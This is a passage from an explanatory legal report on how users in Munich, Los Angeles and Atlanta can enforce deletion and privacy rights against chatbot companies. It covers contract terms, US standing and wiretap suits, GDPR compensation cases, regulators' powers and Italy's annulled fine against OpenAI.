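If a company breaks its promise, its terms also determine where the user can complain. The table compares OpenAI's US terms of January 2026 and Anthropic's of October 2025 with the general terms that Google (May 2024), Meta (January 2025) and Microsoft (September 2025) apply to many of their products. The details of Anthropic's US terms come from a machine-generated summary, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Consumer Terms*.

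| Company | Disputes with US users | Most a US user can recover | Disputes with EU consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Arbitration, no class actions; California law | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is higher | Local courts, local law |
| Anthropic | Courts in San Francisco; California law | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is higher | Irish law, but users may sue in local courts under local law |
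| Google | Courts in Santa Clara County; California law | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is higher | Local courts, local law |
| Meta | Courts in northern California; California law | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is higher | Local courts, local law |
| Microsoft | Arbitration, no class actions; law of the user's state | One month's fees, or $10 for a free service | Irish law plus local consumer protections; local courts available |

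Arbitration replaces the judge and jury with a private arbitrator whose decision is very hard to appeal. A ChatGPT user with a complaint must first try to settle it with OpenAI for 60 days. After that, a single arbitrator hears the case, by video if possible. The clause covers disputes that arose before the terms existed and requires each user to bring claims individually. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration firm handles them in batches of up to 50. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and they can still use small claims court.

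The ban on class actions probably matters more than the loss of a judge. A lawyer who would turn down a single $100 case might take a million of them together. Some states refused to enforce such bans in consumer contracts until the Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal arbitration law overrode those states' rules. An arbitrator could still order OpenAI to delete one user's chats, which may be all that the user wants, but the user would have to go through the whole procedure, and the order would not help anyone else. Companies outside the contract also try to use the arbitration clause. In December 2025, Microsoft told a federal court that ChatGPT subscribers suing it over its cloud deal with OpenAI were trying to dodge the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*).

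### Why Europeans cannot sign these rights away

None of the five companies imposes arbitration on consumers in the EU, largely because such a clause would probably be void. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that a consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair, and does not bind the consumer, if it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense, contrary to good faith. The directive's examples of terms that may be unfair include those that stop consumers from going to court or force them into arbitration outside the ordinary legal rules. In *Mostaza Claro* (2006), a case about a Spanish mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice held that a national court must annul an arbitration award based on an unfair clause even if the customer did not object to the clause during the arbitration. Separate EU rules let consumers sue at home if a company directs its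 business at their country, and consumers cannot waive this right before a dispute arises.

The GDPR's right to erasure does not depend on the contract, and the regulation contains no procedure for waiving it in advance. A company also gains nothing by writing broader permissions into its terms, because the GDPR's contract basis for processing data covers only what the service needs. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* leave the privacy policy outside the contract, but this hardly matters to a user in Munich, who does not need the policy to demand deletion.

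A freelancer in Munich who pastes a client's documents into a personal ChatGPT account may have weaker contract rights than a consumer. OpenAI's European terms contain an addendum for business use that imposes California law, San Francisco courts and the $100 cap. The directive protects only consumers, so the freelancer may have to accept those terms in a dispute over, say, lost work. But the GDPR protects people whether or not they are consumers and lets them sue where they live, so the freelancer could still demand erasure of their own data and go to a German court if OpenAI refused.

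European terms still contain clauses that may mislead people. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms that six chatbot services offered to EU consumers in November 2025. Two annotators read each company's documents and answered the same 59 questions about them. Every company except DeepSeek accepted that the consumer's local law applied, but most limited their liability with phrases such as "to the extent permitted by law" without explaining what the law permitted. *Terms of (Ab)Use* argues that the terms are probably unfair under the directive, though a court would have to decide that clause by clause. Its practical point, that a consumer without a lawyer may obey a restriction that does not bind them, is easier to accept.

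Mistral, a French company, also limited disputes to courts in France, and DeepSeek limited them to courts in China. Pandit and colleagues think EU law lets Mistral require all its EU consumers to use French courts, but the rules on consumers suing in their home country suggest otherwise. An EU court would probably reject DeepSeek's clause applying only Chinese law. A consumer who won there might still struggle to enforce the judgment in China.

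Some US states, including California and Virginia, also void any contract term that waives the rights their privacy laws grant. A user in Los Angeles therefore cannot sign away the CCPA's deletion right, whereas the user in Atlanta has no statutory deletion right in the first place.

### The case for contract, and the reply about bargaining power

Defenders of the US approach can point out that contracts sometimes protect data better than the GDPR does. Under a zero-retention agreement, a provider stores neither a business customer's prompts nor the chatbot's answers, except where the law or checks for misuse require it. The customer then has little to delete and no backups to worry about. The customer's lawyers can also negotiate audits, notice of security breaches and compensation. OpenAI's *Business Terms* are separate from the terms consumers accept, and Anthropic's business customers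 were exempt from the five-year retention rule.

Competition may also help consumers. Anthropic spent $8 million on Super Bowl advertisements in 2026 to publicise that Claude would carry no ads. OpenAI applies the same deletion schedule in Georgia and Germany, and several companies offer temporary chats that they do not use for training. No US federal law required any of this for adults. If privacy attracts customers, a company has a reason to offer it to everyone, and can do so faster than a legislature can pass a law.

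Businesses get better terms because they can bargain for them. A bank has lawyers who read the contract, and the provider loses a lot of money if the bank leaves. A consumer gets the same document as millions of others and can only accept it or leave. Paying for a subscription changes little, since OpenAI and Anthropic apply the same training default to paying and free consumers. Anthropic revised its consumer policy again in July 2026 to add language on age and identity checks, while its business customers remained under separate terms, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*.

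Competition did not preserve Anthropic's old default of not training on chats unless users opted in. By early 2026, all five leading chatbots that Christakis studied trained on users' chats by default. Users could still turn training off, but most people don't change default settings.

Some of the protection that businesses get by contract also comes from law. The GDPR requires a company to have a written contract with any firm that handles personal data on its behalf, and HIPAA requires something similar of hospitals. A German insurer or a US hospital asks for strict terms partly because it would break the law without them.

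The delete buttons that Americans use may exist because Europe and California require deletion and running one system for everybody is cheaper. Companies do not always treat users equally where the law does not require it. For example, according to Christakis, users outside the European Economic Area and the UK who turn off Google's "Keep Activity" setting lose features that rely on saved chats, such as personalisation, while users inside keep them.

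## Who can sue, and what harm they must show

Contract claims over broken privacy promises are weak in the US, so a user who wants to sue a chatbot company usually needs a statute with a private right of action, which lets individuals, and not only the government, sue over violations. To sue in federal court, the user also needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury. Most complaints that a company has merely kept a chat fail one of these tests.

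### Private suits under state privacy laws

Most general state privacy laws don't allow private suits and leave enforcement to the state's attorney general. If a company ignores a deletion request from a user in Virginia, the user can appeal to the company and then complain to the attorney general, who doesn't have to take up the case. Washington's health-data law does let users sue. Disagreement over private suits has helped keep Congress from passing a general privacy law.

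California's CCPA lets consumers sue only over data breaches. Under section 1798.150, they can sue if someone stole certain kinds of unencrypted personal information because the business failed to take reasonable security measures. They can claim their actual loss or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. Osano, a privacy software company, puts the fixed sum at $100 to $750 per consumer per breach, and an inflation adjustment raised the range to $107 to $799 in 2025. If hackers stole the Los Angeles user's name and chats about Crohn's disease, the user might recover a few hundred dollars.

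The same user can't sue if OpenAI ignores a deletion request. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the right to sue "shall not be based on violations of any other section". People also can't use a CCPA violation as the basis for a private suit under another law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which normally lets people sue over business practices that break other statutes.

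The limits go back to a bargain in 2018, when campaigners withdrew a ballot initiative on privacy in return for a statute. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Consumer Privacy Act* says that the first amendments, a few months later, narrowed individuals' ability to recover damages. The Act still lets consumers sue over other violations in one situation. After a breach, a company can sometimes avoid paying the fixed sum by correcting the problem within 30 days and promising in writing to commit no further violations. If it breaks that promise, the consumer can sue over any later violation of the Act. Ignoring a deletion request might count as such a violation, but only someone whose data had already leaked could sue over it.

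### TransUnion and the letter in the desk drawer

Even where Congress has given individuals the right to sue, federal courts dismiss claims from people who can't show a concrete injury. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit agency TransUnion sold lenders and car dealers an add-on that compared customers' names with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. In February 2011 a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his name was on a "terrorist list", so his wife had to buy it.

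Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act for himself and 8,184 others, arguing that TransUnion had not taken reasonable care to keep their files accurate. A jury awarded each of them about $7,300, more than $60 million in all, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then split the class by five votes to four. The 1,853 people whose misleading reports TransUnion had sent to businesses during the seven months at issue could claim damages, because their injury resembled defamation, which courts have long recognised.

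For the other 6,332 people, the alert had stayed in TransUnion's own files. The majority assumed that TransUnion had broken the law in their cases too, but held that they had suffered no concrete harm. It compared them to the target of an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

A user whose chat a company merely keeps is in much the same position as those 6,332 people. The majority quoted an earlier appeals ruling that "retention of information lawfully obtained, without further disclosure" had traditionally given nobody grounds to sue. That ruling, *Braitberg v. Charter Communications* (2016), is even closer to a dispute over chats. Federal law requires cable companies to destroy customers' personal information once they no longer need it, and lets customers sue. A former customer sued after discovering that Charter still had his address, phone number and Social Security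 number about three years after he cancelled, but he lost because he could not show that this had harmed him. Another cable customer lost a similar case in Chicago a few months later. So even if Congress gave every American a right to delete their chats and to sue over it, federal courts might still refuse to hear someone whose only complaint was that the company had not deleted them.

One reply for the user is that the 6,332 class members in TransUnion v. Ramirez compared their injury to defamation, which requires publication. The Supreme Court also counts intrusion upon seclusion, the tort of prying into someone's private affairs, as a concrete harm, and a person can commit it without telling anyone what they found. But the user sent the chat willingly, so they would have to argue that keeping it after a deletion request was itself an intrusion.

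The user could also rely on distress. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the 6,332 class members had not shown that they knew about the alerts in their credit files, and the majority left open whether distress over a known risk would count as harm. A user who is distressed to learn that a company kept their deleted medical chats therefore has an argument that the Court has not rejected.

Human review makes the user's case stronger. The TransUnion class argued late in the case that employees and printing firms had seen the alerts, and the majority answered that courts generally want evidence that someone had read a document and not just processed it. The contractors who rate ChatGPT conversations read them, but a user would need to find out whether a contractor had read theirs.

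A user who wants deletion instead of money can ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. A risk of future harm can be enough to seek one if the risk is imminent and substantial. The majority thought the risk that TransUnion would send out the remaining files was too speculative, and a user would likewise have to show that OpenAI was likely to leak or misuse the chat.

#### How lower courts have applied the rule

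In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that a woman had no standing to sue over software that recorded her clicks on a pet-supplies website. In February 2026, a San Diego judge went further in a case about the health website Verywell Health. The judge held that disclosing a man's health-related search terms did not injure him when nothing tied them to his own medical history, according to Inside Class Actions' *Sensitive Search Terms Not Enough to Establish Article III Standing Under Popa* (2026). Chatbot users should find this test easier to pass because a prompt describing the writer's own Crohn's flare-up is plainly about the writer, while a search for "Crohn's disease" could come from a student.

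Article III of the Constitution, the source of the standing rule, binds only federal courts. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, suggest that a plaintiff who sued the voice-AI company SoundHound left out a federal claim to stay in state court, where standing rules can be less strict. Companies can often move large class actions to federal court, but if the federal judge finds no standing, the case normally goes back to state court. State court does not help a Californian whose deletion request was ignored, because the CCPA gives them no right to sue over it in any court.

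### Wiretap suits over chatbots

American lawyers have instead turned to laws against eavesdropping. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 law written with telephones in mind, allows private suits and sets damages of at least $5,000 per violation without proof of loss, according to the National Law Review. The federal Wiretap Act also allows private suits but usually permits interception if one party to the conversation agrees.

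These laws are poorly suited to complaints about retention. CIPA's section 631 punishes outsiders who intercept a conversation, but OpenAI is a party to a user's conversation with ChatGPT. Section 632 also forbids a party to record a confidential conversation without the other's consent, but a user who can scroll through their chat history knows that the company is recording it. The suits therefore concern AI companies that listen in on other people's conversations, or chatbot companies that pass chats on to third parties.

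| Case | Allegation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Google's AI listened to customers' calls to other companies | Judge let it proceed, February 2025 |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | An AI assistant took a Domino's pizza order, card details included, from a caller who thought she was talking to staff | Judge let it proceed, August 2025 |
| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | RingCentral's AI analysed calls to a dental company | Dismissed, January 2026 |
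| *Thele v. Google* | Google switched on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default | Dismissed, July 2026; plaintiffs have amended their complaint |
| Otter.ai litigation | An AI notetaker recorded people in online meetings | Judge let it proceed, August 2026 |
| *Couture v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT's website sent users' queries to Meta and Google | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss it |

The main dispute is over when an AI supplier counts as an outsider. If it works only as the restaurant's tool, the restaurant has in effect recorded its own call. In *Ambriz* the judge asked whether Google was capable of using the calls for its own benefit, such as improving its models, and did not require proof that it had done so. Google's contracts barred it from using the data without its customers' permission, but the judge thought that irrelevant because Google was still capable of using it. The *Taylor*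 court used the same test, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). Holland & Knight (2026) describe another court using it in a case about the call-analysis company Invoca.

The judge in *Lisota* reached the opposite result under federal law, which exempts a communications provider that listens in the ordinary course of its business. Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026) reports that the judge considered using call data to refine the AI at least incidental to the service. A chatbot company could make the same argument about training on chats.

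The capability test also helps plaintiffs less with standing. In *Thele*, the plaintiffs alleged that Gemini could read their private messages but did not identify anything it had actually read. Inside Class Actions summarizes the ruling as requiring plaintiffs to allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do. The judge refused to consider an injunction because the plaintiffs could switch the feature off. On that reasoning, a default setting that most users never change is hard to challenge in federal court, because anyone who knows enough to sue also knows how to turn it off.

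#### Suits against chatbot companies

The claim in *Couture* is closer to what an ordinary user might worry about. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google*, Amargo Couture of San Diego filed the suit in May 2026 on behalf of everyone in the US who had used ChatGPT's website, which would include the user in Atlanta. Couture alleges that tracking code on the site sent users' private queries and identifying details to Meta and Google. The complaint asks for the Wiretap Act's fixed damages, which are $100 per day of violation or $10,000.

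OpenAI argues that Couture consented by accepting its terms and privacy policy, which state that it may disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). OpenAI can legally argue this while also maintaining that the policy is not part of the contract, because a person can consent to a practice by being told about it. But together, the two positions let OpenAI defend itself with a policy that users can't easily use against it.

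Other companies have successfully used consent as a defense. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Meta had secretly captured a user's voiceprint, because the user had agreed to the use of his data when he signed up (Law360, *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*). This defense fails if the company hides its terms. A month earlier another judge refused to enforce the clause that sends disputes over xAI's Grok to Texas, because neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms (Law360, *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*).

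Two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September 2026 over its use of outside reviewers, alleging that the company had misled them about how private their conversations were. They have a better chance of proving a concrete injury than someone who complains only about storage, since they allege that strangers read the chats. But they may struggle to show that anyone read their own chats, and OpenAI can point out that the reviewers don't see usernames.

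No suit of this kind against a chatbot company had produced a verdict by December 2026. In *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, Dinzeo (2026) sees the Otter.ai ruling as an early sign of how judges may treat the suits over ChatGPT and Grok. The closest verdict on health data came in August 2025, when a San Francisco jury found that Meta had broken CIPA by collecting data from users of the period-tracking app Flo.

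### A broken privacy promise: Rodriguez v. Google

The strongest evidence that Americans can sometimes sue is a case about a Google account setting called "Web & App Activity", part of which controls what Google saves from other companies' apps and websites. Anibal Rodriguez and others turned it off. Google kept collecting data about what they did in other companies' apps, through analytics code the app developers had installed, but did not link the data to their accounts.

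In September 2025 a jury in San Francisco found Google liable for invasion of privacy under California's constitution and for intrusion upon seclusion. It awarded $425,651,947 of the $31 billion the plaintiffs had asked for. The class covered about 98 million phones across the US, so the award came to about $4 per phone, according to Fortune's *Google $425.7 million verdict for spying on users' smartphones* (2025).

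Rodriguez's lawyers did not need a privacy statute. Because their complaint was that Google had collected data after promising not to, they also did not need to show that anyone outside Google had seen the data or that Google could name the people it described. Google later argued that collecting de-identified data could not be highly offensive, citing the appeals court's ruling in favour of Microsoft. According to Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026), Judge Richard Seeborg answered that nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading people. A chatbot company that continued training on the chats of users who had opted out would face a very similar claim, and so might one that kept chats after promising to delete them.

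The plaintiffs did not get their data deleted, however. After the verdict they asked for an order that Google stop collecting the data, delete what it had and destroy any algorithms and models built with it. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (2026), Seeborg refused all of this on 30 January. His reasons would apply to many disputes over chats:

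- Collecting the data was not illegal in itself. Google had broken the law by misdescribing what it did, and it had since changed its wording to state that it can collect data not associated with an account, whatever the settings.
- The plaintiffs had not shown that Google's continued possession of the data would do them irreparable harm, which a permanent injunction requires.
- The jury's award already reflected the value of what Google had taken, including its ability to make money from the data in future.

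Google may therefore keep the data, and any models it built with it, for about $4 a phone. Seeborg also refused to make Google hand over a further $2.36 billion in profits. MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he rejected Google's request to overturn the verdict and the plaintiffs' request for a new trial. According to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*, he awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $146.8 million, about a third of the award, which leaves less than $3 per phone. Google filed its notice of appeal in September, and the appeals court has not yet heard the case.

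Settlements can secure remedies that Seeborg would not order. Bloomberg Government's *Google's Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms* reports that in 2024 Google settled a class action over Chrome's Incognito mode by agreeing to delete data and change its policies, though the class received no money. Other settlements include neither deletion nor policy changes. In August 2026 the appeals court in San Francisco approved a $62 million settlement over Google's location tracking in which all the money goes to lawyers and outside organisations. The judges accepted that paying every class member was infeasible, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*.

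### Suing under the GDPR

Article 79 of the GDPR lets anyone sue a company they think has used their data unlawfully. They can sue in the EU country where they live or in one where the company has an office, without first complaining to a regulator. A user in Munich who wants a chat erased has to show that one of the grounds in Article 17 applies. They don't have to show that keeping the chat harmed them, whereas the cable customers in the US lost because they couldn't show that kind of harm.

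Article 82 of the GDPR separately gives people a right to compensation for "material or non-material damage". A company avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The EU's Court of Justice has had to decide how much distress counts as non-material damage.

In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings from details such as their address. It inferred that one man probably sympathized with a particular party. It never passed the guess on, but he was upset and felt exposed, and he claimed €1,000. The court held that a GDPR breach does not by itself entitle a person to compensation, because they must also have suffered damage. It also held that national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

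The first half of that ruling resembles *TransUnion* in requiring harm beyond a breach of the law. TransUnion's alerts and the guess about the Austrian were both embarrassing labels in a company's own files. But the Austrian could claim for how the label made him feel, whereas the American court required a kind of harm that judges had traditionally recognised.

*Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23), decided in September 2025, confirmed that negative feelings can be enough to claim compensation. A bank employee had accidentally sent someone else a message about a job applicant's failed salary negotiations through the career network Xing. The applicant felt humiliated and feared that this person might tell other employers. heise online's *Job application data breach* reports that the court accepted worry and annoyance as damage that a company may have to compensate, provided the applicant proves having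 felt them because of the breach. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non-material damages under the GDPR* (2025) reports that the court also held that neither fault nor an injunction affects the amount.

The same judgment held that the GDPR does not provide an order against future misuse to someone who has not asked for erasure, though national law may, as Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* explains. The applicant had not asked for erasure but wanted the bank forbidden to repeat its mistake, and the German courts had already granted that order. *Quirin* therefore changes little for a user who wants an old chat deleted. It matters more to someone who wants to keep their chat history and have a court forbid future misuse, because whether they can get that order would depend on the country where they sue.

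#### What courts award

European courts award small sums to most people who have suffered nothing worse than losing control of their data:

- Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 in November 2024, in a case over a leak of data on some 533 million Facebook users. It held that losing control of one's data is damage in itself, even without proof of fear or misuse.
- The EU's General Court awarded €400 in January 2025 to a man whose data the European Commission had sent to the US without a valid legal mechanism. The Commission's case was a first for such transfers and went to appeal.
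- A court in Leipzig awarded a Facebook user €5,000 in July 2025 because Meta had tracked the user across other websites and apps.
- In a case about a disclosure by the EU's anti-fraud office, the General Court awarded €50,000. JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* lists a withdrawn professorship and medically proven effects among the reasons.

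Someone whose chat OpenAI kept for a few months too long would probably receive an amount near the bottom of this range. The Leipzig decision suggests that a court could award more if a company had secretly used years of intimate conversations.

### Collective actions in Europe and the Cologne ruling

A €100 claim is seldom worth a lawyer's time, so collective lawsuits matter in Europe too. Directive 2020/1828, which member states have had to apply since June 2023, lets approved organisations such as consumer associations sue on behalf of consumers over breaches of listed EU laws, including the GDPR. The organisation can seek an order to stop a practice, compensation, or both. It doesn't have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss to get the order, so the standing problem in *Thele* has no European equivalent.

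Each EU country decides whether consumers must opt in to a collective compensation claim or are included unless they opt out. Germany requires them to opt in. After the Federal Court of Justice's ruling on the Facebook leak, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) brought a collective case against Meta in Hamburg that affected users can join for free. In the US, everyone who fits the class definition is usually included automatically, which is how *Rodriguez* covered 98 million phones.

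In the best-known European attempt to use a collective action against AI training, the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Cologne court for an urgent order to stop Meta from training on public posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta planned to start.

The judges thought no less intrusive method would serve Meta's purpose as well. Meta had announced its plans, told users in its apps, let them object or make their posts private, and removed details such as names and email addresses from the data. Public posts can also contain sensitive information about people who never agreed to its publication. The court decided that Article 9's ban on using such data would apply to Meta's training only once the person concerned asked for the data to be removed. That reading is generous to Meta, because it puts the burden on people who may not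 know a post about them exists.

The decision was final for the urgent proceedings, but the association could still have brought a full case. The court decided the claim on its merits within weeks, whereas a US judge would first have asked which plaintiff the training had injured.

### What one user could expect to recover

| What the company did | User in Munich | User in Los Angeles | User in Atlanta |
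|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored a deletion request | Order to erase the chat; about €100 for proven loss of control or worry | No suit under the CCPA | No deletion right to enforce |
| Kept chats it had promised to delete | Order to erase; about €100 or more | Damages for invasion of privacy, probably a few dollars in a class action | Possibly the same, because OpenAI's terms choose California law |
| Passed chats to outsiders without consent | Compensation, higher if the outsider read or used them | At least $5,000 under CIPA | Up to $10,000 under the Wiretap Act, if the judge grants it |
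| Let hackers steal chats through poor security | About €100 or more | $107 to $799 | Proven losses only, in most cases |

American law offers more to people who want money than to people who want a chat deleted. In theory, a Californian whose chats reached an advertiser could win fifty times what the German court suggested for a leak. But arbitration clauses make the American sums harder to obtain, and no user had won any of them from a chatbot company by December 2026.

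The costs of suing also differ. An American pays their own lawyer even if they win, unless a statute provides otherwise, and filing a federal case costs $405. If the class is large enough, lawyers will work for a share of the winnings, so a class member pays nothing upfront but has no control over the case. In the US, plaintiffs' lawyers can demand a company's internal documents before trial. German courts rarely order companies to hand these over, so the user in Munich depends mostly on an access request to find out what OpenAI has kept.

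In Germany the loser pays both sides' lawyers and the court fees. These can add up to several hundred euros even in a dispute over €100, which is a deterrent for someone without legal insurance. The user can reduce the risk by first asking the company to erase the chat and suing only if it refuses or doesn't reply. If OpenAI deleted the chat after the user sued, that could end most of the case, but the court would usually order OpenAI to pay the costs if the claim had been sound.

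## What regulators can do and what they have done

Suing over one undeleted chat costs more than the user is likely to win, even in Germany. Complaining to a regulator is free, and a regulator can inspect a company's records, which a user can't do. European regulators must deal with every complaint they receive, while most American ones choose which to pursue.

### Powers over a company that won't delete

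Article 57 of the GDPR requires a data protection authority to handle each complaint, investigate it as far as appropriate and tell the person the result within a reasonable time. A person who hears nothing for three months can take the authority to court. An authority can demand documents, order a company to erase data and ban a particular use of data. In 2024 the Court of Justice held, in a case about a Budapest district's Covid aid payments, that an authority can order erasure even when nobody has asked for it. If a company has violated people's rights or had no legal basis for using their data, the authority can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

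A user in Munich can therefore insist that the authority investigate, but not that it punish the company. Later in 2024 the same court ruled that an authority that finds a breach does not have to fine the company or take any other step if the company has already fixed the problem.

The FTC acts mainly under a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of that law. Instead, it usually negotiates an order that binds the company for 20 years, and it can seek about $53,000 for each violation of the order. It can seek fines for a first violation under some narrower rules, such as those on children's data. People can report a company on the FTC's website, but the reports only go into a database for investigators.

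Because the FTC relies so much on deception charges, its cases often depend on what a company has said. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over "Active Listening", an AI marketing service. The three firms had to pay $930,000 in total to settle allegations that they made false claims to the customers who bought it. A chatbot company that openly said it kept every chat for ever would be much harder to charge with deception.

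California's attorney general and a specialised agency, CalPrivacy, both enforce the CCPA. CalPrivacy may decline to investigate a complaint, but it must tell anyone who files a sworn complaint, in writing, what it has done or plans to do and why. A user in Los Angeles can therefore get a reasoned answer, as a user in Munich can. Virginia's attorney general must give a company 30 days to correct a violation before taking action, so a company that ignores a deletion request can avoid any penalty by complying within that time. Georgia's attorney general can act against deceptive businesses but has no deletion right to enforce.

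| Regulator | Duty to answer a complaint | Power to order deletion | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection authority | Yes | Yes | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| FTC | No | Through a settlement or a legal proceeding | Usually none for a first breach; about $53,000 per violation of an order |
| CalPrivacy | Written reasons, if the complaint is sworn | Can order the company to stop a breach | $2,663 per violation; $7,988 if intentional or involving a minor |
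| Virginia's attorney general | No | Through a court | $7,500 per violation, after 30 days to correct it |

The maximum US penalties are low, but they apply to each violation. If a company ignored deletion requests from 100,000 Californians, CalPrivacy could in theory seek $266 million.

American regulators have also collected large sums. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay the FTC $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order, which is more than any fine under the GDPR. Google agreed in 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion over location tracking and other practices. Because both companies settled, neither could appeal, whereas companies routinely challenge European fines in court. However, users have no way to make American regulators take up a case.

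### How one EU authority comes to lead

A chatbot company that keeps chats too long usually does so in every EU country at once. To avoid 27 separate investigations, the GDPR gives the leading role to the authority of the country where the company has its main EU office. Lawyers call this system the one-stop shop. Suppose the user in Munich complains that OpenAI has kept a deleted chat:

1. The user writes, in German, to the Bavarian authority that supervises private companies.
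2. That authority checks whether the practice affects people in several countries and where OpenAI has its main EU office, which is in Dublin.
3. It passes the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead authority.
4. The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.
5. If the DPC rejects an objection, the EDPB settles the dispute by a binding vote.
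6. The DPC issues the final decision to OpenAI, and the Bavarian authority informs the user. If the complaint fails, the Bavarian authority issues the rejection, so that the user can challenge it in a German court.

There are two main exceptions. The lead authority can leave a case to another authority if it affects people in only one country, and any authority can take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. A company with no EU office has no lead authority, so it may face investigations in every country where it has users.

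The system spares users from dealing with a foreign regulator, and the other authorities can correct a lenient one. In 2021, they objected to an Irish draft that proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million, and the EDPB's vote led to a fine of €225 million. But most complaints about large chatbot companies wait in the same queue, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have their main EU offices in Ireland. From April 2027, a regulation that the EU adopted in 2025 will generally limit cross-border investigations to 15 months.

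### Italy's case against OpenAI

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without an office in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, imposed an emergency ban on OpenAI's use of Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

The Garante lifted the ban subject to conditions. OpenAI had to publish a proper privacy notice, let people object to training and check users' ages. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, ask it to correct false statements about them, or to erase the statements if correction was technically impossible. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April.

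The Garante continued its investigation and opened formal proceedings in January 2024. Its decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), fined OpenAI €15 million. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by an Italian law firm, lists the charges:

- OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 breach.
- It had trained its models without identifying a legal basis.
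- Its privacy policy was inadequate.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and websites. It did not charge OpenAI with refusing to delete anyone's chat.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the breach. On 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised that company as OpenAI's EU office, which made the DPC OpenAI's lead authority. The Garante responded by handing the DPC the part of the case about conduct it regarded as continuing, and kept the violations it regarded as finished before that date.

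The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, but the court considered only its claim that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company opens its main EU office before the final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches. The court replied that a judge would then have to examine the breach to determine which regulator had the power to handle the case. It also noted that other European authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Dublin. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

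#### Whether anyone can still punish the launch

ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to take up the charges. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Christakis and the Italian lawyer Giulio Monga doubt that it can. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the company's office in its country, and that OpenAI had no recognised office in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. The court removed the Garante's power without showing that Ireland had gained it, so there may be no authority that can punish OpenAI for what it did in 2022 and 2023. They think the question should go to the EU's Court of Justice.

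They also worry about the incentive the court's reasoning creates. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no EU office. If DeepSeek opened one a month before a fine, the court's reasoning would cancel that fine and every other pending case against the company. According to PPC Land, a company could launch without an EU office, wait out the first investigations and then choose its regulator.

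The gap probably matters most for one-time breaches, such as failing to report a leak within 72 hours. Keeping a chat is a continuing use of data, so the DPC can act on any chat that OpenAI still holds, regardless of when the user wrote it. The ruling also came from a single judge in a court of first instance, and as of June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

### The argument that no fine has survived

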